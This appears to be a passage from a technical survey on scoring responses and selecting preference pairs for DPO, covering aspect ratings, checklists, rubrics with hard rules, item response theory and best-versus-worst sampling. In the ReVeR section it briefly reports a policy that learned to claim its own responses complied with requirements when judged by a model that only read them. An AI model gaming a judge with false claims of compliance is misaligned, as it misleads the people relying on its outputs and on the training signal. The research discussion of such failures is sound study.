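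Overlapping aspects have the opposite effect, because the quality they share counts twice. If four aspects are uncorrelated and have equal weights and the same spread, any two of them account for half of the variance of the combined rating. If two of them have a correlation of 0.8 and the other pairs stay uncorrelated, the joint share of those two rises to 64 percent.

UltraFeedback's aspects seem to overlap. In one example, a user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. For instruction following, GPT-4 gave a short answer a 3, a somewhat longer one a 4 and two detailed ones a 5. It justified the 4 by saying that the answer could have covered more factors. The user hadn't asked for that detail, so the rating partly measured how informative the answer was, which is also part of helpfulness. A preference for detail can therefore count twice in the mean, though one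 example can't show how common this is.

### HelpSteer's attributes and learned weights

Some schemes rate aspects for which a higher score isn't always better. In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, human annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An equal mean of these ratings would make little sense, because it would reward every increase in complexity or verbosity. A developer can give verbosity a negative weight to offset the tendency of long answers to score well on the other attributes, or a positive weight if users want more detail.

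Ratings like these can also train a reward model that predicts each attribute separately. HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B Reward and the smaller ArmoRM as models trained on ratings.

ArmoRM, released in 2024, learns the weights as well. It predicts ratings for a range of attributes, including those of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and a small additional network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

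$$s(x,y) = \sum_a g_a(x)\, r_a(x,y).$$

The weights $g_a(x)$ depend on the prompt $x$, so correctness can count for more in a mathematics question and safety for more in a dangerous request. The network learns these weights from preference pairs, so they reflect the priorities in those pairs.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) illustrates how much the weights matter. The study used ArmoRM to rescore 500 random pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that contains only chosen and rejected labels. With its usual weights, ArmoRM agreed with 74.6 percent of the labels. Its safety rating alone agreed with 45.2 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with 73.0 percent.

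The study concludes that the labels contain a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That is plausible, but 45.2 percent is close enough to half that the safety rating looks nearly unrelated to the labels, not opposed to them. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety-related conversations, so the safety rating may have had little to measure on many prompts. The result is a reason not to use UltraFeedback's labels to teach safety, but it doesn't show that they teach models to be unsafe.

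### Ratings, language and length in CantoneseLLM v2

Recent pipelines often combine a judge's ratings with properties that a program can measure. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a combined score like this to repair two models that were supposed to reason in Cantonese. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning in 64.5 percent of responses.

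For each of 60,850 prompts, the model being repaired wrote four candidates. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them from 1 to 5 on relevance, thoroughness of the reasoning, completeness of the answer, use of natural Cantonese in the reasoning, and overall quality. The composite score also included the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The score used the logarithm of each length, so going from 100 to 200 characters added as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

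A candidate couldn't be the chosen response if its reasoning wasn't in Cantonese, or if it had no reasoning and an overall rating below 3. The chosen response also had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and their composite scores had to differ by at least 1. Only 12,204 prompts (20 percent) yielded a pair for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 14,679 (24 percent) did for the larger one.

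Cheng and colleagues originally expected to know in advance which responses would be better. They generated two of the four candidates with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive and labeled those two as positive, but the judge's ratings did not match these labels.

| Average rating | With the extra instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, larger model | 3.53 | 3.78 |
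| Overall quality, 8-billion-parameter model | 2.79 | 3.25 |
| Thoroughness of reasoning, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.71 | 3.02 |

In the smaller model's ratings, the plain candidate scored higher than the detailed one on 54.2 percent of prompts, lower on 19.9 percent, and the same on the rest. Training on the original labels would therefore have favored the response the judge scored lower in more than half of the pairs, so Cheng and colleagues used the measured scores to choose the pairs. An instruction meant to improve responses can add useful variety, but it is weak evidence of which response is better.

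Training on the pairs raised the smaller model's average on a set of Cantonese and English benchmarks from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. The larger model gained 2.27 points. But both the composite and the rules favored length, and nothing rewarded obeying the prompt. When a benchmark asked for only the letter of the correct option, the share of responses that complied fell from 70 percent before DPO to 10 percent after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to the pair selection. The aspects also overlap, since completeness, thoroughness and two measures of length all tend to reward longer text.

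For a later stage of reinforcement learning, they multiplied some of the terms instead of adding them:

$$R = m_{\text{lang}}\; g_{\text{fmt}}\,\big(0.5\,r_t + 0.5\,\bar r_a\big).$$

Here $r_t$ measures success at the task and $\bar r_a$ averages three measures of reasoning steps and length. The format check $g_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0 or 1, and the language factor $m_{\text{lang}}$ lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer with $\bar r_a = 0.6$ scores 0.8 if its language and format are right, 0.4 if the language factor is 0.5, and 0 if it fails the format check. If the language factor were added instead of multiplied, a high score on the other measures could offset a low one for language.

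### Sorting pairs by aspect in MAPES

A developer can also keep the aspects separate during training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, sort UltraFeedback's pairs by the aspect on which the chosen response leads by the most. If the chosen response has ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the rejected one has 4, 4, 2 and 4, the gaps are 1, 0, 2 and 1, so the pair goes in the honesty group.

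The method still relies on an overall preference to decide which response counts as chosen. Of 43,080 pairs that passed the initial checks, Kim and Lee discarded 5,417, or 13 percent, because the chosen response wasn't rated higher than the other on any aspect.

| Aspect | Pairs assigned |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14,169 |
| Honesty | 11,393 |
| Instruction following | 6,352 |
| Truthfulness | 5,749 |

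These counts partly reflect the rule for ties. When several aspects share the largest gap, the pair goes to whichever of them comes first in the order helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following. Kim and Lee set aside some pairs for validation and reduced every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 5,457 pairs per aspect.

Kim and Lee trained a separate set of added weights on the pairs assigned to each of four aspects, merged the four sets into one model, and then trained the merged model further. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 41.18 to 49.02. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 42.28. When they assigned the pairs to aspects at random but kept the other steps, the average was 45.25.

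Sorting therefore helped, but random groups still beat ordinary DPO by 3 points, so much of the gain came from the other steps. Sorting raised the Arena-Hard score from 24.7 to 34.2 and the IFEval score from 34.4 to 39.9, but left the TruthfulQA score almost unchanged.

Kim and Lee also measured how much the four aspects differ in the changes they favor in a model. For each aspect, they computed the change in the model's weights that would most favor the chosen responses. The average similarity between the directions of these changes was 0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and the lowest was 0.39, for helpfulness and instruction following. Even after sorting, the four groups would therefore change the model in partly the same way. Because all the similarities were positive, a single update could improve all four aspects at once, at least at the start of training.

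## Checklists and rubrics written for each prompt

Fixed qualities such as honesty and helpfulness apply to every prompt, so they don't spell out what a particular user asked for. If a user wants a reply in Spanish with no commas, a rating of instruction following covers both requirements, but the judge has to notice them and decide how much each one counts. Some developers therefore have a language model write separate criteria for each prompt. The simplest form is a checklist, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no requirement.

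### From failed answers to a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, describe a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF. Despite the name, it makes preference pairs for DPO. The prompts are 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each prompt goes through these steps:

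1. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt, which gives a set of answers of varying quality.
2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the prompt and the answers and writes a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.
3. The policy writes two new responses.
4. The large model, now acting as the judge, scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times with random sampling, and the average becomes the item's score.
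5. If a program can check the item exactly, such as a required keyword, the program awards 0 or 100. The item's score is then the average of the program's score and the judge's.
6. The response with the higher weighted mean becomes the chosen one.

The weighted mean combines checklist items the same way it combines aspect ratings, except that each prompt has its own items and weights. The items are yes-or-no questions, but scoring them from 0 to 100 allows partial credit, and averaging 25 scores makes exact ties unlikely.

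Viswanathan and colleagues then kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest score gap on any single checklist item. Selecting pairs by the gap in overall score worked about as well. Discarding 90 percent of the pairs made the trained model much worse under either rule.

In early experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An outline of a cover letter, for example, can mention the applicant's experience and motivation without being a letter the applicant could send. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It required a response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suited the context.

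Grading with 25 scores per item took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 40 hours with five. Five scores per item gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistent gains on FollowBench.

### Five scorers compared

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs from five scorers. Two were reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. The other three used the 72-billion-parameter judge. One averaged UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings, one gave an overall score from 0 to 100, and one used the checklists. Like the checklist scores, the overall score was an average of 25 samples, and its prompt was nearly identical to the checklist prompt.

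FollowBench adds constraints to a prompt one at a time, and its column gives the share of constraints met. The InFoBench column gives the share of a prompt's requirements met. The IFEval column averages that benchmark's four scores, which corrects a small error in the printed average for Skywork. AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

| Scorer | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
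|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 77.3 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Four aspect ratings | 74.6 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Overall score | 75.2 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist pairs improved the model on all five benchmarks. Skywork led the checklist on the two general chat benchmarks, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. Its lead on Arena-Hard grows to 1.9 points when scores are adjusted for style. The checklist also trailed ArmoRM and the aspect ratings on AlpacaEval. A developer who mainly wants answers that people or judges like in open conversation has reason to choose Skywork.

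The comparison with the overall score is the most informative because both methods used the same judge, scale and number of samples. The checklist did better on every benchmark, by 2.9 to 8.0 points. Program checks account for some of this gain, but probably not most of it. On FollowBench, the model met every constraint on 70.3 percent of prompts with the overall score, 73.8 percent with checklists but no programs, and 75.3 percent with checklists and programs.

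The gains warrant some caution because IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench all test whether a response meets stated requirements, which is what the checklists reward. The IFEval gain also depends on the scoring rules. The share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 75.0 to 77.3 percent under the loose rules, which ignore some surface formatting, but only from 72.5 to 72.6 percent under the strict rules.

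FollowBench's breakdown by type of constraint is harder to interpret. The checklist model did best on content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates, meeting 66.4 percent of them, up from 60.0 before training. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction. However, the program checks mostly test format, yet removing them lowered the content score to 55.2 and raised the format score from 64.0 to 68.7, which looks more like noise than a real effect.

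RLCF was less useful for a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. When Viswanathan and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 38.8 to 51.7 percent, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations reached 55.8 percent. Leaving the program checks out of RLCF raised its result to 55.3 percent.

### What the scores look like on single responses

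Three prompts from the study, each with two responses, show how much the scorers differ. The table gives the judge's checklist score before any program checks.

| Prompt and response | Skywork | Overall score | Checklist, judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a greeting into Spanish: correct translation | 25.5 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Same prompt: gibberish in several languages | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
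| Write a sentence with "dense": a dense forest | 33.1 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Same prompt: a dense layer of vegetation | 8.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects fire command: English answer | 77.2 | 100.0 | 83.6 |
| Same prompt: answer that switches to Chinese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

The correct translation and the gibberish both received an overall score of 100. The checklist had separate items for whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, and the judge gave the gibberish 0 on both. The program that checked for Spanish wrongly gave it 100, but that program determines only half of one item's score. If these were the only two items, the gibberish would get a checklist score of 25, compared with about 96 for the correct translation.

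The two sentences with "dense" are equally good answers, and their checklist scores are nearly equal. Skywork's scores for them differ by 25 points, as much as its scores for the correct translation and the gibberish do. Preference pairs made from such gaps could teach the policy to prefer one harmless wording over another. The examples illustrate possible failures but don't show how common they are. The overall score did penalize the answer that switched to Chinese.

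On RewardBench, the checklist scorer was usually less accurate than the reward models. It scored 88.5 percent on reasoning and 71.4 on safety, compared with 98.1 and 93.0 for Skywork. On the difficult chat pairs it scored 80.7, between ArmoRM's 76.8 and Skywork's 89.9. Viswanathan and colleagues generated the checklists for this test without sample responses, so the figures may understate the accuracy of the checklists used for training. They also say RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training.

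### Hard rules and principles

A weighted mean lets a polished style make up for a broken rule. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by dividing criteria into hard rules and principles. A hard rule is a requirement, such as a word limit, and is scored 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that a response can have to some degree, such as clarity, and is scored as a whole number from 0 to 100.

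Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, uses two 4-billion-parameter models. One reasons about the prompt and writes the rubric without seeing any responses. The other scores each response separately and can run short Python programs to count words or letters. Both learned by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and Wang had that model write rubrics and score the responses in 41,388 pairs with known preferences, then kept the 73 percent of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

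The total score is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101},$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar p$ is its average principle score. The average can't exceed 100, so the second term is always below 1. Meeting one more hard rule adds a full point. Principles can therefore decide the order only between responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

Suppose a rubric has three hard rules and two principles. The table also gives the equally weighted mean of all five criteria, where each hard rule met scores 100.

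| Response | Hard rules met | Principle scores | ReVeR score | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40, 20 | 3.30 | 72 |
| B | 2 | 100, 95 | 2.97 | 79 |
| C | 3 | 85, 75 | 3.79 | 92 |

C scores highest under both methods, but they differ on which response scores lowest. ReVeR's formula produces the pair C over B, which trains the policy to follow the third rule. The equal mean produces C over A, which trains it to write better while still following all the rules.

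The priority holds only between the two types. All hard rules count the same, however important they are. In one of Liu and Wang's cases, a user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. Neither response named a college, which broke one hard rule. The response with 16 p's scored 3.10, and the one with 13 scored 2.00. The order is right, but the higher-scoring response met three of four hard rules without answering the question.

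This case also shows the value of running a program. Another scorer, Rubric-ARM, had the same rule about the letter in its rubric, but its judge only read the responses. The judge preferred the response with 13 p's in all three repeats, regardless of which response came first.

### ReVeR's results with DPO

To make pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and Wang sampled eight responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest. They divided each score by the maximum possible for its rubric and kept a pair only if the two results differed by more than 0.05. When a rubric has three hard rules, two responses that meet the same number of them can form a pair only if their average principle scores differ by more than about 20 points, so small differences in vague qualities rarely produced a pair.

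ReVeR was compared with Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, two 8-billion-parameter scorers that write a rubric and then compare responses in pairs. IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF test whether responses obey stated constraints. The average weights the four benchmarks equally and includes some scores not shown in the table.

| Source of the pairs | IFEval, strict | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Average |
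|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 72.1 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 72.6 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR | 77.1 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 57.9 |

ReVeR's average gain of 4.0 points is more than double that of the best pairwise rubric scorer. As with RLCF, most of the gain comes from tests of explicit constraints. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so the differences of 1 or 2 points on Arena-Hard could be due to chance, but the gains on IFEval and MulDimIF are larger.

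The experiment doesn't show which part of ReVeR matters most, because ReVeR differed from the other methods in the source of the criteria, the form of scoring, the rule for combining scores and the use of programs. The gains were concentrated on constraints that a program can check, which suggests that running code was important. Judges that only read responses also pose a risk in reinforcement learning, where one policy learned to claim that its own responses complied.

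### When the rubric writer earns a reward for separating responses

Liu and Wang trained a second version of the rubric writer with reinforcement learning. For each pair with a known preference, the writer received a reward of 1 if its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher, and 0 for a tie or the wrong order. This training made the rubrics vaguer. The table compares the rubrics on RubricBench, a benchmark with rubrics that experts wrote from the prompts alone. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's.

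| Measure | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instruction following, before | Instruction following, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, share of all criteria | 48.2% | 37.8% | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Agreement with expert rubrics | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Tied pairs | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Preferred response scored higher | 52.7% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% |

The rubric writer gets no reward for a hard rule that both responses meet, while a principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separates them. The criteria that disappeared from the rubrics included explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters. Words like "accurately", "practical" and "engaging" became more common.

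Accuracy hardly changed, because the new principles broke ties but weren't very reliable. The second version ordered instruction-following pairs correctly 77.1 percent of the time when hard rules decided, but 46.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when principles decided. Principles did somewhat better over a wider set of benchmarks, where their average favored the preferred response in 58 to 59 percent of the pairs that tied on hard rules.

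The effect on the trained model is unclear. With DPO, the second version averaged 57.4, half a point below the first. With reinforcement learning, the second version scored higher, at 57.4 against 56.6. A developer who rewards a rubric writer only for separating responses should still expect its rubrics to drift away from what the user asked for, and an accuracy benchmark may not show the drift.

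### Criteria from the prompt or from the responses

A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, calls criteria "task-grounded" if they come from the requirements of a task and "behavior-grounded" if they come from a model's outputs. It counts RLCF's checklists as task-grounded because they list constraints taken from the prompt. But RLCF also uses failed answers to write its checklists, while ReVeR writes its criteria from the prompt alone. Evidence is mixed on whether sample answers lead to better criteria.

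Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists written from the prompt alone with checklists written with sample answers, using the same prompts. The share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met reached 72.8 percent with the prompt-only checklists and 75.3 percent with the others. Strict accuracy on IFEval was 69.5 and 72.6 percent, respectively. There was no real difference on InFoBench. The researchers suggest that a checklist written from the prompt alone may merely repeat it, while sample answers add information about what can go wrong.

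Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found a much larger difference in preference accuracy. They tested on JudgeBench, which has pairs of difficult responses, and PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
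|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| With sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| With sample responses, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges much less accurate. Adding sample responses recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the judges did better than they had without a rubric in only one of four cases. Refining the criteria produced consistent gains. If more than two of eight sample responses met a criterion, a model split it into finer ones. The procedure also removed near-duplicates and criteria that favored a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. An accuracy of 42.9 percent is worse than guessing, possibly because many pairs tied and ties counted as errors. Yes-or-no criteria that every response meets would produce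 such ties.

Liu and Wang argue for writing criteria from the prompt alone, because criteria drawn from a set of responses can miss a requirement that all of them satisfy or all of them violate. They compare ReVeR's first version with Rubric-ARM, whose rubric writer learned from contrasts between good and bad responses. On RubricBench, ReVeR's rubrics agreed more closely with expert rubrics, with F1 scores of 32.1 against 23.6 on chat and 46.3 against 34.9 on instruction following. But the experts also wrote their rubrics from the prompts alone, so the benchmark favors rubrics written that way.

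The results may disagree partly because different models wrote the criteria. Viswanathan et al. and Shen et al. mainly used models from 2024 with fairly direct prompts. ReVeR's writer learned from a 2026 reasoning model that was instructed to consider how a response could fail while looking relevant. Reasoning about failures could partly substitute for sample answers.

The best source also depends on how the developer will use the scores. If every candidate violates a requirement, leaving it out of the rubric doesn't harm their order within the prompt. But the omission matters if the developer keeps a prompt only when its best response scores above a threshold, because a chosen response that fails the requirement could then get through.

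A source document can also supply criteria. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for every step. The model read a document, wrote a question about it, answered the question up to 32 times and wrote a rubric of at most five criteria. It then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion and took a weighted mean. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a DPO pair, unless their lengths differed by more than 100 words.

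This raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 70.3 to 72.3 on IFEval and from 50.1 to 53.8 on Arena-Hard. The rubric may not have been the main cause. In a test with the base version on medical questions, scoring without a rubric was only slightly worse, as long as the model still had the document. The rankings also correlated only weakly with a stronger model's across all answers (0.34), but they matched the stronger model's order for the best and worst answers 85 percent of the time.

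### Adding up the criteria

A weighted sum is the usual way to combine criteria, and the weights can noticeably affect accuracy. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0 percent with equal weights, 72.4 percent with weights that a language model assigned, and 73.3 percent with weights that corrected for overlap between criteria. The correction uses unlabeled responses to estimate which criteria tend to agree, and reduces their joint influence. Accuracy was higher with all three sets of weights than with no rubric, so the choice of criteria mattered more than the choice of weights.

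The best evidence for giving some criteria priority comes from work on models that answer questions about images. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) divided each rubric into essential and additional criteria. A judge gave each response no credit, half credit or full credit on every criterion, and the total was a weighted sum, with weights from 1 to 3. The judge scored each response three times, and the researchers used the median.

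A chosen response also needed full credit on every essential criterion, except that one could get half credit. A rejected response had to fail at least one, or get half credit on two or more. The two weighted totals had to differ by at least 5 points. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, a large gap in the totals was not enough to make good pairs. When they dropped the requirements on essential criteria but kept the rest of the procedure, the trained model's average on their own benchmark fell from 61.0 to 58.4, below the original model's 59.5.

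Yu and colleagues also compared the rubrics with a simpler filter that checked whether the final answer was right. On three public benchmarks of diagrams, charts and visual reasoning, the original model averaged 81.1. Training on pairs from the simpler filter lowered this to 75.8, and training on pairs from the rubrics raised it to 82.7. Frontier models wrote the rubrics, sometimes with access to human-written answers, so the rubrics contained more information than the correct answer alone.

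Strict priority, as in ReVeR, goes further than a gate because higher quality can never make up for breaking a hard rule. It suits requirements that are clear and easy to check. If the rubric writer wrongly labels a preference as a hard rule, that mistake can determine which response in the pair is preferred.

A third method is item response theory, which Schmidt and colleagues used to put search queries on a common scale. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate the quality $z$ of a response from the full pattern of criteria it meets. Their model is

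$$P(\text{criterion } j \text{ met}) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $b_j$ and $a_j$ are again the criterion's difficulty and sharpness. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The score is the value of $z$ that best explains the verdicts, together with a starting assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around zero.

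This can separate responses that tie under a sum. In the paper's example, two responses each meet four of five equally weighted criteria, so both score 0.80. One misses only the easiest criterion and the other only the hardest. 科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese press report on the method, gives their estimated qualities as 1.61 and 1.00, respectively.

However, a harder criterion doesn't always count for more. If all criteria are equally sharp, the formula gives the most weight to the one whose verdict is most predictable at the response's level of quality. For example, a response with a quality near 1 has about a 98 percent chance of meeting a criterion with difficulty −1 and a 16 percent chance of meeting one with difficulty 2. The relative weights are 2.43 and 1.81, so missing the easy criterion lowers the estimated quality by more than meeting the hard one raises it.

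The method also replaces the developer's importance weights with a measure of how informative each verdict is about overall quality. This makes sense if all the criteria measure roughly the same thing, but it is less suitable when they conflict or when one matters greatly for its own sake. For example, the presence of a required safety warning may be only weakly related to how good the rest of a response is, but the developer may still want it to count heavily.

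Yazdani and colleagues tested the method with reinforcement learning, not DPO. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than when trained on a weighted sum. The method scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model only once, so these results are weak evidence that the method improves training.

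The saving in judge calls looks more useful. The same estimates can be used to pick the criteria that are most informative about the current responses. Judging only half of the criteria, picked this way, gave a result within 0.1 points of the weighted sum over all criteria. The method also reduced the number of tied pairs on every dataset and policy, by 2 to 58 percent. For DPO, fewer ties would mean fewer random choices, but nobody has tested whether the resulting pairs are better.

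### Detailed criteria in AIR and RLCF

These gains seem to contradict the AIR study, in which He and colleagues found that detailed guidelines made preference labels worse. Several differences between the two kinds of study could explain the conflicting results.

The most important difference is probably how the judge used the criteria. AIR added the questions written for each prompt to the judge's long pairwise prompt, and the judge still gave each response a single overall score. In RLCF and ReVeR, the judge scored one response on each criterion and a formula combined the scores, so the judge never had to weigh all the criteria at once.

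AIR's questions also came from a small model, while RLCF used a 72-billion-parameter model that had seen sample answers. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, poorly made criteria were worse than none, which makes it more likely that AIR's questions were part of the problem.

The benchmarks also differ. AIR measured general chat, reasoning and coding, while RLCF and ReVeR gained most on explicit constraints. On Arena-Hard, which all three studies used, RLCF's checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 3.3 points and ReVeR's first version improved it by 1.3, both before adjusting for style. Skywork, which uses no written criteria, did slightly better than the checklists.

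RLCF also didn't test the prompt that did best in AIR, a short request for one overall score with no criteria. Its overall-score judge used a long prompt that described what scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 meant, with an example of each. The checklist therefore beat a detailed prompt of the kind that did badly in AIR. A direct test would have one judge score the same responses with AIR's short prompt and with a checklist, then train a separate model on each set of pairs. Until someone runs that test, the case for checklists is strongest for prompts with several specific requirements, especially when a program can check some of them.

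## Picking the chosen and the rejected response

Once every candidate has a score, the developer still has to choose which two responses to train on. Five candidates make 10 possible pairs, and 200 make 19,900.

The most common rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Another pairs the highest-scoring response with one chosen at random from the rest, as Hugging Face did when it made Zephyr's training pairs from UltraFeedback. Many experiments have used the resulting set of about 64,000 pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) used it to study the setting $\beta$. A third approach takes responses from fixed positions in the distribution of scores, such as two standard deviations below the mean. A developer can also pick the pair before scoring, so that the judge evaluates only two responses or none.

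The number of candidates matters as much as the rule. The table shows where the chosen and rejected responses lie on average, in standard deviations from the mean, if the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses, the higher one chosen | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Best of 4 and a random other | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Best and worst of 4 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
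| Best and worst of 5 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Best and worst of 30 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Best and worst of 200 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| Best of 200 and worst of 5 | +2.7 | −1.2 |

With best-and-worst selection, generating more candidates makes the chosen response better and the rejected one worse. Improving the chosen response seems clearly helpful, but making the rejected response worse may not help.

### More samples can train a worse model

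In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested best-and-worst selection with 5 to 200 responses per prompt. They used DPO to train two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one supervised fine-tuned and one instruction-tuned. Each model generated responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses.

More samples didn't reliably help any of the four models. On AlpacaEval 2, the fine-tuned Llama's results went up and down, Mistral-7B-Instruct's improved slightly and then declined, and the other two models' mostly declined. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a later run with 400 samples. The last column is calculated from the normal distribution.

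| Responses per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Average position of the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.23% | −1.2 |
| 20 | 46.88% | −1.9 |
| 60 | 42.98% | −2.3 |
| 200 | 43.11% | −2.7 |
| 400 | 42.01% | −3.0 |

All of these models did far better than the starting model, which scored 23.75 percent. But the best result came from generating 20 samples, and generating 400 gave a result 3 points worse than generating 5.

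To find out which responses cause the decline, Xiao and colleagues took seven responses from each set of 200: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained each of the four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

Pairing a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ did best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18 percent, compared with 34.63 percent for a narrower pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$. Even so, none of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

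Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie at $\mu-2\sigma$, but their results with 400 samples suggest a looser rule. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Position of the rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
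| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | – |

When the chosen response had the highest score, rejecting a response at $\mu-2\sigma$ was only 0.9 points better than rejecting an average one, and each model was trained once. When the chosen response was at $\mu+2\sigma$, the advantage was clearer, at 3.9 points. The large losses came when the rejected response was either the worst or nearly as good as the chosen one.

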